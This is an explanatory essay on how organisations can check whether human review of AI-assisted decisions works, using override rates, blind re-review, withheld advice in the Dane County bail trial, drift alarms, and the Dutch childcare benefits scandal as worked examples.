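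*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends splitting override rates by ward, specialty, seniority and role. If a senior specialist overrides most alerts and a junior doctor accepts most of them, the specialist may be using knowledge the model lacks, or the junior doctor may need training. Small numbers of cases also limit these comparisons. For example, a reviewer who overrides 2% of cases in the long run has a 13% chance of overriding none in her next 100. The comparison is fair only if reviewers get similar cases, which random assignment would ensure.

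Setting a target for overrides would make the figure useless, because reviewers could meet it by overriding arbitrary cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which people only appear to be in control. It proposes examining escalations, near-miss reports, the quality of overrides, and whether reviewers were actually able to change outcomes.

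### Deciding a sample again

Blind second review would quickly show the difference between the two offices. Suppose a second reviewer decides 100 accepted cases from each office without seeing the recommendation or the first decision, and an expert panel settles any disagreement. If she recognises every mistake, she should find about nine at Office B and usually none at Office A. If she recognises only half, she should still find four or five at Office B.

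A second reviewer will miss errors that she is inclined to make herself. In the face and tissue-sample experiments, people kept making an AI's errors when they judged without its advice. A reviewer who uses the same model every day could therefore confirm its mistakes without having seen its answer, so it would be safer to choose someone who doesn't use it.

A change of expert can also look like a change in the model. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a service in which one radiologist at a time scored a sample of the AI's outputs from 0 to 1 on where it marked the image and how it interpreted it. Staff averaged the scores into a percentage and sent monthly reports to the developer. A new radiologist took over in the 15th month, and the paper acknowledges that this may have affected the results. If both radiologists had scored the same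 50 images, their scores would have shown how much of any change came from the scorer. The radiologists could also see the AI's answers when they graded them, so the review was not blind.

### Deciding some cases without the AI

None of these checks shows whether decisions are better with the model than without it. The Dane County trial can address this question because it withheld a pretrial risk assessment in about half of cases, chosen at random. Its early data suggested that the assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a slightly updated version of those data. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, with no deposit.

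The judge's decision agreed with the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. The override rate alone could not have shown this, because it does not include how often the judge would have agreed without seeing the recommendation.

To find out whether decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved after release on a signature. Let g be the number of people who would return to court if released that way. The judge's errors are the people in this group who had to post bail, plus those released who then failed to return:

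errors = g − (released and returned) + (released and failed to return)

Nobody knows g, the number of people who would return if released, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without the assessment, so it cancels out of the difference between the two error totals. Suppose that, per 1,000 hearings, 540 released people return and 60 don't when the judge has no assessment, compared with 585 and 65 when the judge has it. The assessment has then prevented 45 unnecessary detentions and added 5 failures to return, which makes 40 fewer errors overall.

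In the real data, the assessment did not significantly change the judge's error rate. For failure to appear and new violent crime, following the assessment automatically would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, whether or not the judge saw it. It recommended bail for too many people who would not have offended. These are interim results from one county, and the assessment is a simple formula based on age and criminal history. A judge who learned how the formula scores people could also have applied that knowledge in cases where the assessment was withheld, which would make its influence look smaller.

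Withholding the AI's advice on some cases also keeps reviewers in practice and gives developers labels that the current recommendation did not influence. Those labels may still be wrong, because they are human decisions. Withholding advice on only a small share of cases may also provide little practice. If a hospital withheld it in 5% of examinations, a doctor who performs 200 a year would do only ten alone.

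The main objection to hiding the AI's advice in some cases is that some people will get worse decisions for the sake of a measurement. Suppose reviewers are right 92% of the time with advice and 88% without it. A hospital that hid the advice in 5% of its 10,000 cases a year would make about 20 extra mistakes a year. It would have about an 80% chance of confirming that the advice helps, provided it eventually learned the right answer in every case. Many clinicians would refuse to hide the advice if the mistakes were missed bleeds.

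The objection is weaker where nobody knows whether the advice helps, as in Dane County. Elsewhere, a hospital can delay the advice until the reviewer has recorded her own decision, so the patient still benefits from it. Reviewers then keep practising making decisions without the AI, and the hospital gets an early warning if their unaided accuracy falls. But this doesn't show what would have happened to patients without the AI, and reviewers may put less effort into an answer they know they can revise.

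### Alarms for drift

Alarms on inputs can go off before anyone knows whether a prediction was right. In the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed, the amount of missing and late data changed before calibration did, or at the same time. But an input alarm won't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same, as with the fake parcel-delivery texts. Alarms on outcomes can detect such a change, but only once the outcomes are known. They can also go off by mistake when staff have acted on a warning and prevented the harm.

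An organisation that watches many measures will also get false alarms. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% false alarm rate per month, the chance of at least one false alarm a month is 64%. Ordinary variation in a single measure can also be large. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a coronavirus model whose AUROC stayed around 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. An alarm set at 0.68 would have gone off without any lasting decline. Chance variation is larger in small groups. The law firm Dechert reports in *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) that the ICO expects employers to review automated recruitment for bias every month. An employer with 20 applicants a month from a minority group would need to combine many months of data to detect a moderate gap.

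Some failures happen before the model runs. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team that has developed and deployed its own algorithms since 2019 and began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. At its hospital, a router uses the information attached to each image to decide which algorithms should run. If that information is wrong, the image may never reach the right algorithm, and the radiologist could mistake the missing result for a clear scan. The team's monitoring plans therefore cover the connections between systems as well as the algorithms.

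According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection. Evidence that monitoring works is even more limited. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that the strongest evidence from live use came from a few studies, mostly in wealthy countries and weighted towards radiology.

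### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when an agency has human reviewers but none of these checks. Tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The main sources on the model are the Dutch data protection authority's *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

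From 2013, the tax office used a model that gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Each month, staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically.

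The staff could not see which indicators had produced a score. They knew only that the system had selected the case, so they had reason to be suspicious but did not know what to look for. They could hold back payment and ask the parents for documents. Amnesty International adds that they could label parents as fraudsters however small the error, and that the tax office had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. A missing signature could be enough for the office to reclaim everything a family had received.

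One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, although the director said it could not produce a high score by itself. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirmed that the model used the indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax office said the model had used it since 2013. The authority found this discriminatory. Under the law, foreigners' entitlement depends on whether they reside lawfully, which the model did not check.

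Retraining removed the nationality indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had objected to it. The tax office attributed this to parents making fewer mistakes, thanks to better information and a better application form. Retraining would not have removed the indicator if it had still helped to predict errors.

Selective checking can make an indicator look predictive when it isn't. Suppose 5% of applications in each of two groups of 1,000 contain errors, and staff check 100 from one group and 20 from the other. They will find about five errors in the first group and one in the second. A developer who treated every unchecked application as correct would conclude that the first group was five times as risky. Checking a random sample from both groups would have revealed that the rates were equal. Mixing these randomly chosen cases with those the model had scored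 as high-risk would also have prevented staff from treating selection as a sign of error.

Bias came from officials as well as the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality, and removing nationality from the model would not have prevented this.

People outside the tax office noticed the problem first. According to Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that officials were recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm when half its parents lost their benefits, almost all of them from foreign backgrounds. The nursery could see what a whole group of families had in common, unlike tax office staff, who each saw one file at a time.

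The data protection authority received tips in April and July 2017. The tax office replied that July that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. In April 2019, its director conceded that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete. The authority visited the office that month and widened its inquiry to nationality in general. The model had never used second nationality, so an inquiry limited to the original complaint could have missed its nationality indicator. Reporting by RTL and Trouw and a parliamentary investigation followed, and the government resigned in January 2021. Computable reported that the authority later fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible, €2.75 million.

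Other agencies have skipped similar tests. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. The French agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did test its model, Smart Check, which selected benefit applications for staff to investigate. Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city found bias in testing and revised the model, then abandoned it when a live pilot still showed some bias, including against women. The pilot worked as a check because the city measured the results by group and was willing to stop.

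### What appeals reveal when few people appeal

The Dutch tax office might have learned of its mistakes from parents' appeals, but a small number of appeals doesn't mean there were few errors. Suppose an agency stops benefits for 10,000 people, 300 of them appeal, and 150 win. At least 150 decisions were wrong. That is the total if everyone with a good case appealed, but it would be 5,000 if the other 9,700 people were as likely to have a good case as those who appealed.

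The agency can narrow this range by reopening a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. If it reopens 200 and finds 30 wrong, it can estimate that about 1,600 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,200 to 2,150. The sample gives a better estimate than the 300 appeals because people did not select themselves into it.

An agency that relies on appeals to find its errors can also misjudge which groups they affect. If it wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and 20 appeal in one group but only four in the other, the first group will appear to suffer five times as many errors. People in the second group may appeal less often because more of them can't afford a lawyer or struggle with official letters.

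Many Dutch parents could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong because, Amnesty International reports, officials consistently refused to explain which information was false or which evidence was missing. The rules also allowed a family to lose its benefits over a missing signature, so an official could correctly reject an appeal and still leave the family with an unreasonable penalty. The success rate of appeals would not have shown that the rule was the problem.

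Even a few appeals can reveal a pattern if the agency records who made them and why. Ten appeals from one nursery, all from parents with foreign backgrounds, would be too few to estimate an error rate but enough to justify reviewing the files of every family there.
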